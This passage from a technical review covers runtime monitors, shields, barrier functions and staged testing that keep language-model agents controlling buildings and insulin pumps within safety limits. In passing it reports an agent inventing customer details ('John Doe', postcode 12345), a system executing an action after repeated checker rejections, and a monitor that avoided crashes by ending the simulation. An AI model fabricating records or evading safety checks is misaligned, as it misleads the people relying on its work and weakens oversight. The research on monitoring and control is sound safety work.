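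*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* (Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) measured how often this happens, using a similar detector and data from real patients. The detector compares the last hour with the last 24 hours. It sounds an alarm if glucose has stayed above its daily average and is still rising while the estimated insulin in the blood is at least 40% above its own average.

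On the data used to tune it, from 20 patients and 62 infusion sets, the detector caught 71.8% of failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day. Results were similar in two other groups of patients. There were 23 failures in about 353 patient-days, so the detector gave roughly six false alarms for each true one. Among patients who recorded their meals, 80.2% of the false alarms came within two hours of eating.

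Detection was also slow, with a median delay of 262 minutes. By then, glucose was typically about 289 mg/dL. A looser rule would respond sooner but would also react to more meals. When patients received a drug that speeds up insulin absorption, sensitivity fell to 44.4%, so a hospital that changes the type of insulin would have to retune the rule.

The pump's pressure alarm cannot replace this monitoring. Many infusion-set faults do not trigger it, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, and a leak may not raise the pressure at all.

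Because there are six false alarms for each true one, the patient should first look at the site and prick a finger, which takes a few minutes. Replacing the set each time would waste supplies and lead patients to ignore the alarm. The patient should be able to release the block after the check, even without replacing anything.

### What a monitor can enforce and what it can only detect

The gateway can block a bolus, but it cannot make someone check the infusion site. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a general account of this difference for gates that decide on each command before it takes effect.

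Such a gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, which in this theory means that every violation becomes definite at a particular step. The gate must also store enough history to recognise that step before it happens. If both conditions hold, it can refuse the command that would break the rule and allow every compliant sequence.

The switching rule meets both conditions, but the rule "every bolus is eventually followed by a meter check" does not. If the gate permits the bolus, the check may never come, yet at no point is it too late for the check to happen. If the gate refuses the bolus, it may have blocked a sequence in which the check would have followed. Ray's example uses payments and confirmations.

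Reversing the order to "no bolus until a meter check" makes the rule enforceable, because the gate can detect whether the check has happened. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests agents against rules of this form, in which the agent must establish every required fact before it acts. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software passed 67.2% of the cases, so a gateway should enforce the order of steps rather than rely on the agent to follow it.

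Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable but does not prevent it. The gateway controls commands, but it can only observe temperatures, glucose, time and what people do.

| Rule | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|
| No second switch within two steps | Refuse the switch |
| No agent bolus until someone checks the site | Refuse the bolus |
| The air cools within 15 minutes of a command | Detect the failure, then sound an alarm or use the fallback controller |
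| Someone checks the site within an hour | Detect the failure, then call someone else |
| Someone eventually checks the site | Nothing, because no moment counts as a failure |

The rule for E04 uses **W** because the ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require the site check to happen eventually, which no gateway can guarantee.

#### Assumptions that physical equipment can break

Ray's theorem treats a refusal as having no effect of its own. That is reasonable for an email or a payment, but when the gateway refuses an insulin dose or a setpoint, the patient's glucose keeps rising or the room keeps warming, so the gateway also needs the safe default described earlier.

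The theorem also assumes that the gate has accurate facts. Ray tested 23 language models on judging whether each of 132 short instructions was a violation. When he set them to miss no more than 5% of violations, every model had to block all the instructions, partly because he had only 35 violations to calibrate them with. At a 10% target, one model, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. Where a meter can supply a fact, a designer should use the meter rather than a model.

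Refusals also change what the agent does next, so recordings of an agent without a gate can't fully predict how it will behave with one. In 949 runs of an agent under attack, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on.

### AgentSpec and ProbGuard

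Researchers have built general monitors for language-model agents, though not for HVAC or insulin. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule for a household robot triggers when the agent is about to pour, checks whether the target is something that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the agent if it isn't. Other responses are to ask the user, run a preset action or have the model reconsider, and only the last leaves the decision with the model.

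They tested it in three settings:

- **Household tasks in simulation.** Without AgentSpec, the agent completed up to 78.57% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With it, the figure was 0% in all ten categories. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- **Computer code.** AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of unsafe executions.
- **Simulated driving.** The car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations. The driving software was not a language model.

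The researchers wrote the household and code rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results show that explicit rules can stop known hazards with a delay of milliseconds, but they give little evidence about hazards nobody listed. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules instead, the rules caught 70.96% of the risky cases. An engineer could use a model to draft rules for a building but would have to look for rules the model missed.

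ProbGuard, from the same research group, tries to intervene earlier. It reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It then counts how often one combination of facts leads to another in recorded runs, and uses these counts to estimate the probability of staying safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

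The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent preserves far more of the work than stopping it does. But the warning is only text in a prompt, and the agent still behaved unsafely in about one of every seven runs.

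In the driving tests, earlier warning came with more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard gave up to 38.66 seconds' notice of a violation but raised a false alarm on every safe drive. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the notice ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that delayed effects are a particular weakness, because the prediction uses only the current combination of facts. The designer has to include insulin on board among those facts. Otherwise, two patients with glucose at 150 mg/dL look identical even if one has no insulin still to act and the other has 3 units. The researchers also learned each model from only 30 runs, while a formal guarantee for the household tasks would take at least 530.

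### When blocking does not complete the task

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. They gave the evidence for this conclusion their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study.

In that study, *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 simulated airline and retail customer-service conversations with two fairly small models. In some set-ups, a second copy of the model checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent unacceptable ones back for revision. In one retail set-up, this second copy intercepted 94.1% of the violations, but the agent completed only 0.6% of the tasks correctly without breaking a rule.

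The checking did not cause this poor result, since the same agent scored 0.0% with no checker. Most of its violations involved invented customer or order details. In one case it entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345 after a customer declined to identify himself, and the system accepted them. In fewer than 1.5% of the checked conversations, the checker rejected three proposals in a row and the system carried out the last one anyway, which a gateway for a pump should never do.

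The size of the problem will differ with stronger models and other tasks. AgentSpec's household agent, for example, lost only about four percentage points on safe tasks. But the point still applies to E04, where the patient never had low glucose but spent most of three days outside the target band, and more refusals alone would not have treated her. When the monitor blocks the agent, a conventional controller should take over the basal rate while someone checks the site.

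## Shields that allow only actions with a safe continuation

A shield uses a model of the system to allow only actions after which safety can still be maintained. It intervenes earlier than a monitor that blocks only the command about to break a rule. Such a monitor can act too late, because by the time a temperature or glucose level is close to its limit, earlier commands may have left no way to stay within it.

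In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, at a point where a check for violations would find nothing wrong.

### Computing the safe states

The designer supplies a safety rule, which separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, and a model, which lists every state that could follow each action. The calculation assumes the environment always produces the worst of these outcomes.

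Let *N(s, u)* be the set of states that could follow action *u* in state *s*. The algorithm starts with *W*₀, all the states that satisfy the rule, and then makes repeated passes. Each pass keeps a state only if it has at least one action whose possible outcomes all survived the previous pass:

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states *s* in *W*ₖ for which *N(s, u)* lies inside *W*ₖ for at least one *u*.

When a pass removes nothing, the calculation has reached a fixed point, *W*. This must happen eventually, because there are finitely many states and every earlier pass removes at least one. The permitted set is then

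*A(s)* = the actions *u* for which *N(s, u)* lies inside *W*.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the same calculation in reverse, starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding states from which the environment can force the system into an unsafe one.

If the system starts in *W*, every permitted action keeps it there, and every state in *W* has at least one permitted action, so the shield always has an action to allow, whatever the agent proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in the model, some course of events would then break the rule whatever the agent did next.

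### A medicine refrigerator, pass by pass

Suppose an agent controls the compressor of a refrigerator that must keep medicines between 2 and 8 °C. In this invented model, temperatures are whole degrees. Each step cools the refrigerator by 1 or 2 degrees if the compressor is running and warms it by 1 or 2 degrees if the compressor is off.

A one-step check permits switching off at 6 °C or below, because the next temperature can't exceed 8 °C. It permits running at 4 °C or above, because the next temperature can't fall below 2 °C. Every temperature from 2 to 8 °C has at least one permitted action, so the first pass removes none of them and the one-step check is sufficient.

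Now suppose the compressor has to rest for at least two steps whenever it switches off. The state must then include what the compressor is doing:

| Compressor | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2–8 °C | 2–8 °C | 2–8 °C |
| Off, with one more step of rest to go | 2–8 °C | 2–6 °C | 2–6 °C |
| Off and free to restart | 2–8 °C | 2–8 °C | 2–8 °C |

Pass 1 removes 7 and 8 °C from the middle row, because another step of rest could take the temperature to 9 or 10 °C. Pass 2 removes nothing, so the calculation is finished.

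Switching the compressor off leads to the middle row, where the temperature must not exceed 6 °C. The first step of rest can add 2 degrees, so the compressor may switch off only at 4 °C or less. At 2 or 3 °C it must switch off, at 4 °C the agent can choose, and at 5 °C or above it must keep running. If the agent switched it off at 6 °C, as the one-step check permits, the refrigerator could reach 10 °C.

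#### Why a longer rest leaves no safe states

If the rest has to last three steps, simple arithmetic suggests switching off at 8 − 3 × 2 = 2 °C. The algorithm shows that this doesn't work. These are the temperatures that survive while the compressor is running:

| Pass | Running states that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2–8 °C |
| 3 | 2 °C and 4–8 °C |
| 4 | 2 °C and 6–8 °C |
| 5 | 2 °C and 8 °C |
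| 6 and 7 | 2 °C |
| 8 | None |

Neither action is safe at 3 °C, because another step of running could cool the medicines to 1 °C and a three-step rest could warm them to 9 °C. Pass 4 therefore removes 4 and 5 °C, since running from either could lead to 3 °C. Later passes remove higher temperatures, and by pass 8 all the off states have gone too. No controller can guarantee 2 to 8 °C with this equipment, so the designer has to change something, for example by shortening the rest or allowing it to end early when the temperature reaches 6 °C.

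Alshiekh and colleagues study a similar problem with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve has to hold each new setting for at least three seconds. Three seconds of filling can add 6 litres, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The model of the tank has 602 states, even though the only actions are opening and closing the valve.

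### Giving the agent the permitted actions

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A language-model agent could receive this list in its prompt and in the schema for its reply, but the gateway would still have to check the reply. If the shield acts after, it replaces the agent's proposed action when that action is unsafe. This works even if the agent has no information about the shield.

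Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. An agent could rank supply air at 16 °C first, 15 °C second and no change third. This avoids another call to the model and preserves more of the agent's intention than a preset replacement would.

A controller penalised for unsafe proposals during training may still propose unsafe actions afterwards, so the shield has to stay in place.

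### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent, but it does have four conditions:

- The model includes every outcome that can really occur.
- The system starts in *W*.
- The shield knows the current state, including how long the compressor has been off.
- Every command passes through the shield.

The rule must also be a safety property, the kind whose violations become definite at a particular step.

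#### Wrong models and disturbances

Suppose somebody leaves the refrigerator door ajar, and the refrigerator warms by 3 degrees per step. The shield permits switching off at 4 °C, and two steps later the medicines are at 10 °C. The proof does not cover this case. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield does not have to meet any further requirements once the real system does something that the model excludes.

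The gateway can at least detect such an error. A rise of 3 degrees in one step is impossible under the model, so the gateway should sound an alarm and switch to a fallback controller as soon as it detects one.

If the model includes the open door, two steps of rest could add 6 degrees, so the compressor could switch off only at 2 °C. Neither action is then safe at 3 °C, and the safe set is again empty. A pessimistic model can thus leave no permitted way to run equipment that works well on most days.

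#### Hidden states

The shield also fails if its estimate of the current state is wrong. Suppose the refrigerator's thermometer can be off by 1 °C in either direction. A reading of 4 °C alone then can't establish that any action is safe, because running is unsafe if the true temperature is 3 °C and switching off is unsafe if it is 5 °C.

Earlier readings may rule out some possible states. If the thermometer showed 8 °C one step ago with the compressor running, the true temperature was at least 7 and is now at least 5, so the compressor can safely keep running. A shield can track every state consistent with its readings and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. This is cautious but feasible for some systems. Koenighofer and colleagues note that computing the best possible policy from partial observations is much harder and can be undecidable.

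#### Accepting a small risk

When no absolute guarantee is possible, a probabilistic shield can allow an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps is at most *ε*, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. Koenighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. With *ε* at zero, the drone took a long detour around a building. With *ε* at 3% or 5%, it took a shorter route, learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield.

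The limit applies to each decision separately, so the risk can accumulate over many decisions. If an agent made one decision an hour and each carried an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a day would be 21%. For an insulin pump, the designer should set an acceptable risk for a month or a year and use it to calculate the limit for each decision.

#### The number of states

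Koenighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle models with billions of states. A building can easily exceed that, since ten rooms with 20 temperature levels each have about ten trillion combinations. The designer can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as energy prices, or compute a separate shield for each room if the rooms barely affect one another. Two other methods avoid listing the states.

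### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h(x)* measures how far a state *x* is inside the safe region. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. The method limits how fast *h* can fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*),

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, the state may move towards it quickly. At the edge, *h* may not fall at all.

If the state changes at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the condition becomes an inequality that the command *u* must satisfy:

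∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*).

Here ∇*h* describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. Of the values of *u* that satisfy the inequality, the filter sends the one closest to the agent's request *a*.

Take the room described earlier, with a heat load of 6 kW and a heat capacity of 2,000 kJ per degree, and suppose it must stay at or below 26 °C. Then *h* = 26 − *T*, and with *Q* kilowatts of cooling the room warms at (6 − *Q*)/2,000 degrees per second. If *α* is 0.001 per second, the condition simplifies to

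*Q* ≥ 6 − 2 × (26 − *T*).

The agent may therefore cut the cooling to 2 kW at 24 °C, but it has to provide at least 4 kW at 25 °C and 6 kW at 26 °C.

The interval between decisions matters too. If the gateway recalculates every five minutes, 2 kW of cooling lets the room warm from 24 to 24.6 °C before the next check, and the limit then tightens. If it recalculates every half hour, the room reaches 27.6 °C before the limit tightens.

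The method also needs an accurate heat load. If the load is really 8 kW, the room can settle at 27 °C, the temperature at which the formula requires 8 kW of cooling. Using the largest plausible load in the formula would prevent this, provided the equipment can deliver that much cooling. An air handler that can provide only 5 kW can't satisfy the condition near 26 °C, so *h* = 26 − *T* would not be a valid barrier for it.

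Finding a valid *h* is often the hard part. For insulin, "glucose minus 70" fails, because a dose has almost no effect on glucose at first and the inequality would permit any amount. The measure has to include insulin on board. For the earlier patient, whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, a suitable choice is *h* = *G* − 40*b* − 110. A dose of *u* units reduces *h* by 40*u* at once, and keeping *h* at or above zero gives

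*u* ≤ (*G* − 110)/40 − *b*,

which is the limit that earlier kept repeated correction doses from adding up to an overdose.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter works out a complete plan each time the agent makes a request. It looks for commands *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₕ₋₁ that

minimise (*u*₀ − *a*)²

subject to

- *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), so that each state follows from the last (here *f* gives the next state),
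- every *x*ᵢ being safe and every *u*ᵢ being within the equipment's limits, and
- *x*ₕ lying in a set *S* where a known fallback controller can keep the system safe.

The filter sends only *u*₀ and repeats the calculation at the next step. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one and hands over to the fallback controller, much as the Simplex architecture does. The designer tightens the limits on the planned states to allow for disturbances.

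Suppose the agent asks to switch off the refrigerator's compressor at 5 °C. Any plan that begins this way includes two steps of rest for the compressor, and the temperature could reach 9 °C, so the filter keeps the compressor running. The filter reaches the same decision as the shield without calculating the safe states beforehand, but it has to solve for a safe plan again at every step.

| Method | When the main calculation takes place | What the designer must know |
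|---|---|---|
| Shield | Once, in advance, for every state | A finite list of states and every possible outcome of each action |
| Barrier function | One inequality per decision | How fast the state changes, and an *h* that the equipment can keep from going negative |
| Predictive filter | One plan per decision | A model that stays accurate for the whole plan, and a safe final set with its own controller |

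### Testing a predictive shield on unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a controller that is safe for one patient stays safe for others. They tested eight reinforcement-learning algorithms that try to keep a measure of harm below a limit during training. The simulated patients were children, adolescents or adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump or type 2 without one, which gave 72 settings across the eight algorithms. Each controller trained on one patient for one day at a time, then treated nine others from the same group for seven days each.

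Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time in the patients they were trained on and 74% to 78% of the time in unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, did badly in both groups, so its poor results came from training rather than from the change of patient.

The researchers then added a shield without retraining the controllers, which recommend boluses and meals. A neural network predicts glucose over the next two hours for each of a controller's most likely recommendations. The shield makes a recommendation less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold.

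With the shield, time in range rose by up to 14 percentage points among patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. Among those with type 1, the gain averaged about 4.5 points across all eight algorithms. The paper's figure of 6.08 is close to the average for the six that improved. Results were mixed for patients with type 2 who did not use a pump. For them, three algorithms slightly increased time in range but made glucose more variable.

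#### Comparison with fixed rules

Kwon and colleagues also tested a rule-based shield. Below 70 mg/dL, it requires the patient to eat and blocks insulin. Below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses. Above 250, it requires a correction dose if less than 2 units are on board. These are the results for two algorithms in type 1 diabetes:

| Algorithm and measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
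|---|---|---|---|
| CPO: time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| CPO: low-glucose events | 12.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| CPO: high-glucose events | 0.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag: time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| PPO-Lag: low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| PPO-Lag: high-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

The predictive shield gives the better overall balance. For type 1 diabetes, though, static rules left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield with all eight algorithms, despite the paper's conclusion that static rules fail. Low glucose can kill within hours, so a designer might reasonably keep a fixed rule that blocks insulin and use prediction to choose among the remaining doses. The study didn't test that combination.

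With the predictive shield, high-glucose events in type 1 diabetes rose slightly for four of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag, although the paper states that the shield consistently reduced both kinds of event.

#### Why this shield is not a bound

This shield makes unsafe actions less likely without forbidding them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an action's probability and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%. A penalty of 5 on the dangerous dose lowers its probability to 40%, and a penalty of 15 lowers it to about 0.003%. If every option has the same penalty, the probabilities don't change.

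The shield also pauses its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. In that range, small errors made it recommend sugar repeatedly, so the researchers left the decision to the original controller. Below 60, the shield strongly favours sugar over insulin. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70, with or without the shield, but a small bolus at 75 could go through without a prediction, so the shield does not keep every command inside *A(s)*.

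Kwon and colleagues prove a conditional guarantee. If the model overestimates glucose by more than *ε* with probability at most *α*, after any action whose predicted glucose passes a threshold of 70 + *ε* mg/dL, glucose stays at or above 70 over the prediction period with probability at least 1 − *α*. They use a threshold of 80, which makes *ε* 10 mg/dL. But the average prediction error on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes was 12.8 mg/dL for adults, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children. These averages include underestimates, which are harmless here, but they suggest that a margin of 10 is too small, especially for children.

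The model's predictions also used the time and size of the next scheduled meal, information that a real pump would often lack. The researchers acknowledge that unannounced meals could invalidate the forecasts.

### A guardrail that learns from text

Language-model agents often receive observations as text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard to judge safety directly from this text. In their main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed. A typical observation gives the distance and direction of each obstacle, and the language model then chooses how to steer.

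The method starts with a margin *ℓ(s)*, the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which becomes negative after a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it steers as safely as possible from then on:

*V* = max over policies of (min over time of *ℓ*).

The safe states are those with *V* ≥ 0. For the refrigerator, *ℓ* would be the distance in degrees to the nearer limit. Switching off at 4 °C has a worst-case value of 0, because the temperature may rise to the 8 °C limit. Switching off at 5 °C has a value of −1, because the temperature may reach 9 °C. ReGuard learns averages from simulated experience instead of calculating the worst case, so its values are not guaranteed.

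Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Llama to estimate this value for each possible action. If the agent's action has a positive value, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest value. The same guardrail worked with three language models of different sizes without any change to the models.

When ReGuard steered the car by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with direct access to the car's true state failed in 13.2%, so reading the situation from text added relatively few failures. GPT-5, prompted to act as a guardrail with minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4%, but it is now an old model and was not trained for this task.

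ReGuard's main weakness is overconfidence, as it detected only 56% of the actions from which its own steering could not recover. In a building or a clinic, missing such an action would delay the handover until the fallback controller could no longer help. A learned guardrail is therefore better added in front of fixed limits than used to replace them.

The experiments also show why a shield has to consider more than the next step. The researchers trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because by the time the monitor detected danger, a crash was already unavoidable. Used alone, the monitor had the lowest failure rate, but it avoided crashes by ending the simulation, which isn't possible with a real car.

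In a further test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice and asked it to write persuasive advice. A driver instructed to heed only urgent warnings still failed in 57.1% of runs, compared with 67.8% without advice. A gateway has a similar weakness if it depends on a person following its advice, for example to check an infusion site.

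### When no action is safe

A power cut, a fault or a manual change can leave a system outside *W*, where the shield permits no action. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for this case, such as a preset action or the safest one available. For example, if the refrigerator is at 10 °C after a power cut, it should run the compressor, even though the next state will be 8 or 9 °C and may still break the rule.

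Whether a state is recoverable depends on the available actions. The earlier patient with 3 units of insulin on board was heading for 30 mg/dL. No insulin command could prevent that, but eating could. If 10 g of carbohydrate offsets one unit of insulin, 20 g would raise the final level to 110 mg/dL. But the gateway can't make the patient eat, so a shield shouldn't count eating as an action it controls.

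#### Allowing partial progress

Recovery often takes several steps, and the system still violates its safety constraints during most of them. A gate that accepts only actions that lead directly to a safe state will block all the intermediate steps. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative with language models that control a simulated power grid with overloaded lines.

Their gate tries each proposed command on a copy of the simulator. It accepts the command if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload gets worse. If *vᵢ* is the overload on line *i*, the rule is

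*vᵢ*(after) ≤ *vᵢ*(before) for every *i*.

The gate reports whether the command completes the recovery, makes acceptable progress or fails. After a failure, the model can try again, with up to three proposals per step.

Checking each line separately matters because the total overload can fall while one line's overload rises dangerously. If two overloads go from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is nearly twice as overloaded. Similarly, if two rooms are 3 and 1 degrees too warm, diverting cold air to the warmer one might leave them 1 and 2 degrees too warm. The total falls from 4 to 3, but the second room gets warmer, which could be unacceptable if it stores medicines.

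| Gate | Recoveries in the main comparison |
|---|---|
| Accepts only full recovery | 0 of 21 |
| Accepts a lower or slightly higher total (best setting) | 9 of 21 |
| Checks every line | 21 of 21 |
| No gate | 1 of 21 |

The 21 episodes were seven runs of each of three scenarios, so they are not 21 independent tests. Across all 24 scenarios, the line-by-line gate recovered in 120 of 120 runs, compared with 96 for the gate that used a total. Besides preventing harm in these runs, the gate led the model to find better proposals by rejecting poor ones.

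Zhou and colleagues also tested the gate in CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use, where the agents managed batteries subject to limits on charge and power export. With the gate that required full recovery, every model succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. With the graded gate, the models succeeded in 10 to 15 runs, depending on the model. In the weakest case, the gate accepted every proposal, but the model stalled before the final step. The gate can keep the agent from making violations worse, but it can't ensure that the agent fixes them. A recovery therefore needs a deadline, after which a conventional controller or a person takes over.

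The gate lets an existing overload grow by 5% per step because the available commands are coarse. Over eight steps, the overload could grow by 48%. A designer can prevent this by also comparing each overload with its level at the start of the recovery.

The simulator is the larger concern. In these experiments, it behaved exactly like the system it represented. A simulated building only approximates the real one, so a command that passes in simulation may still make conditions in a room worse. The gateway should therefore compare the measured result of each step with the simulator's prediction before it accepts another command.

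The gate also checks only one step ahead. That is adequate when a command takes full effect at once, as in the grid simulator. It could be dangerous with insulin, because each repeated dose would look harmless on the copy until the insulin acted. For correction doses, the gate should therefore also apply the limit that counts insulin on board.

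## Testing the agent and its limits before giving it control

Any of the limits described so far can fail. An engineer may enter 81 °C instead of 18 °C, a room may warm faster than its model predicts, or a gateway may fail when two commands arrive in the same second. The agent may also be no better than the controller it replaces. Engineers can find most of these problems before the agent controls any real equipment.

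### From old records to limited control

Sarkar proposes testing the insulin controller LLM-T1D first on replayed real sensor and pump data, then in shadow mode, supervised studies and outpatient trials. A similar order suits buildings, with simulated faults added after the replay. No standard appears to set entry and stop criteria for language-model agents, so the ones below are suggestions.

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
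|---|---|---|
| Replay of old records | The records cover every operating mode and some past faults | An experienced operator or clinician judges any request dangerous |
| Simulation with injected faults | The simulator predicts records that nobody used to tune it | A simulated room or patient leaves the safe range, or the fallback controller fails to take over |
| Shadow mode, on live data | The gateway has passed its own tests and the agent has read-only access | The gateway would have refused more than 1% of requests, or readings often arrive too late |
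| Advice to an operator | Shadow mode has covered a heating and a cooling season, or several weeks for a pump | Operators approve planted errors, or reject more than a few suggestions as unsafe |
| Limited writes | Operators catch the planted errors and seldom need to correct the agent | An interlock trips, a reading leaves its safe range, or a command has an unexplained effect |

After a stop, the team should find the cause and repeat the earlier stages that could have revealed it. The team should set the criteria for each stage before it begins, because people who want their project to succeed may otherwise excuse a fault.

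Testing an agent by replaying recorded data takes few resources, but the recorded readings don't change in response to the agent's commands. Suppose operators kept the supply air at 16 °C one afternoon, and the agent requests 14 °C when given that record. The next reading still comes from a room cooled by 16 °C air, so the agent may infer that its command did nothing and request 12 °C. The engineer should therefore give the agent the actual commands and readings up to that point before each decision, and judge each request separately.

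A simulator responds to the agent's actions, and the engineer can safely introduce faults into it. For a building, these might include a stuck valve, a frozen reading, a duplicated command and a ten-minute network failure. Li and colleagues built a good range of faults into the simulator for DiabAgent. It has eight glucose sensor models and five pump models, and its sensors can lose data or read falsely when someone lies on them. Their 32 scenario designs also combine events, as in E04, where an infusion site leaks while a sensor drifts. The engineer should keep some faults and patients hidden from the developers, since the controllers that Kwon and colleagues tested did worse in patients they had not trained on.

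The simulator needs its own test. An engineer could tune it on records from January to March and compare its predictions for April with the April records. If it is sometimes wrong by 1 °C, the agent should pass only if it keeps the simulated room at least 1 °C inside the room's temperature limits.

Shadow mode exposes problems that don't show up in tidy records, such as mislabelled sensors, late readings and outages at the company that hosts the model. The gateway should process every request as if it were real and log the action it would have taken. As in replay, though, the agent's commands are not carried out, so it never observes their effects.

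In the advice stage, a person reads each suggestion and decides whether to carry it out. People may stop checking, as the nurses who overrode 93% of soft-limit warnings probably did. The software can measure this by occasionally showing a plainly wrong suggestion and blocking it if the operator accepts. If operators accept several of these, their approval of the agent's real suggestions is weak evidence that those suggestions are correct.

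With limited writes, the agent might control one air handler within a narrow range, during working hours and with an operator on site. Randomly assigning weeks to the agent or the conventional controller makes the energy comparison fairer. For insulin, this stage is a clinical trial, which needs ethical approval and, in the United States, usually the FDA's permission.

### Sending the gateway the worst possible commands

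A well-behaved agent may never send a command that the gateway should stop. To test the gateway, the engineer should therefore replace the agent with a program designed to cause harm.

The test program can start by sending forbidden commands. If the allowed supply air temperature is 13 to 18 °C, the program sends 12.9, 18.1, 55, a negative number, an empty reply and "thirteen". It also sends otherwise valid commands with an expired time stamp, the same insulin dose twice, and two doses at once that are each acceptable but together exceed the cap. The gateway has to handle every command correctly, and even a single failure is a bug to fix.

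The program then sends the worst commands that the gateway permits, to test whether the limits are tight enough. Under the rate limit given earlier, 0.5 °C every five minutes, it can drive the supply air from 13 to 18 °C and back in 100 minutes, or about 14 times a day. The engineer can check in simulation whether the rooms and the chilled-water valve tolerate that. To test the insulin limits, the program requests the largest permitted dose at every opportunity, in simulated patients who are more sensitive to insulin than the gateway assumes.

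If a simulated patient's levels fall dangerously low even with the limits in force, the patient's safety depends on the agent's good judgement. Tighter limits may solve this, but they may also block doses that patients need. If they do, the agent's reliability becomes part of the safety case, and the designer needs much more evidence to demonstrate it.

Four runs of the same simulated scenarios separate the contributions of the agent and the limits:

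| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | The performance that the agent has to beat |
| Agent with the gateway | The performance that users would get |
| Agent without the gateway | How much that performance depends on the limits |
| Worst-case program with the gateway | The most harm the program can do within the limits |

Some failures show up only on the real equipment. Before the agent gets write access, someone should unplug the network cable, stop the gateway in the middle of a command, and cool the freeze thermostat's sensing tube until the thermostat trips.

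### How far building trials have got

Few studies have gone beyond simulation. Of 66 studies, Neubauer and colleagues classified 63 as research only, three as near-term and none as ready for use. The four pilot papers among them describe only three deployments, because two report on the same office.

Fifteen of the 66 studies are about control. Twelve of these used only simulation, one used past data from a commercial building, and the other two are the papers on that office. One of the twelve, on a hospital's chillers, is presented as a field study, although its tests ran in a simulator calibrated to the plant.

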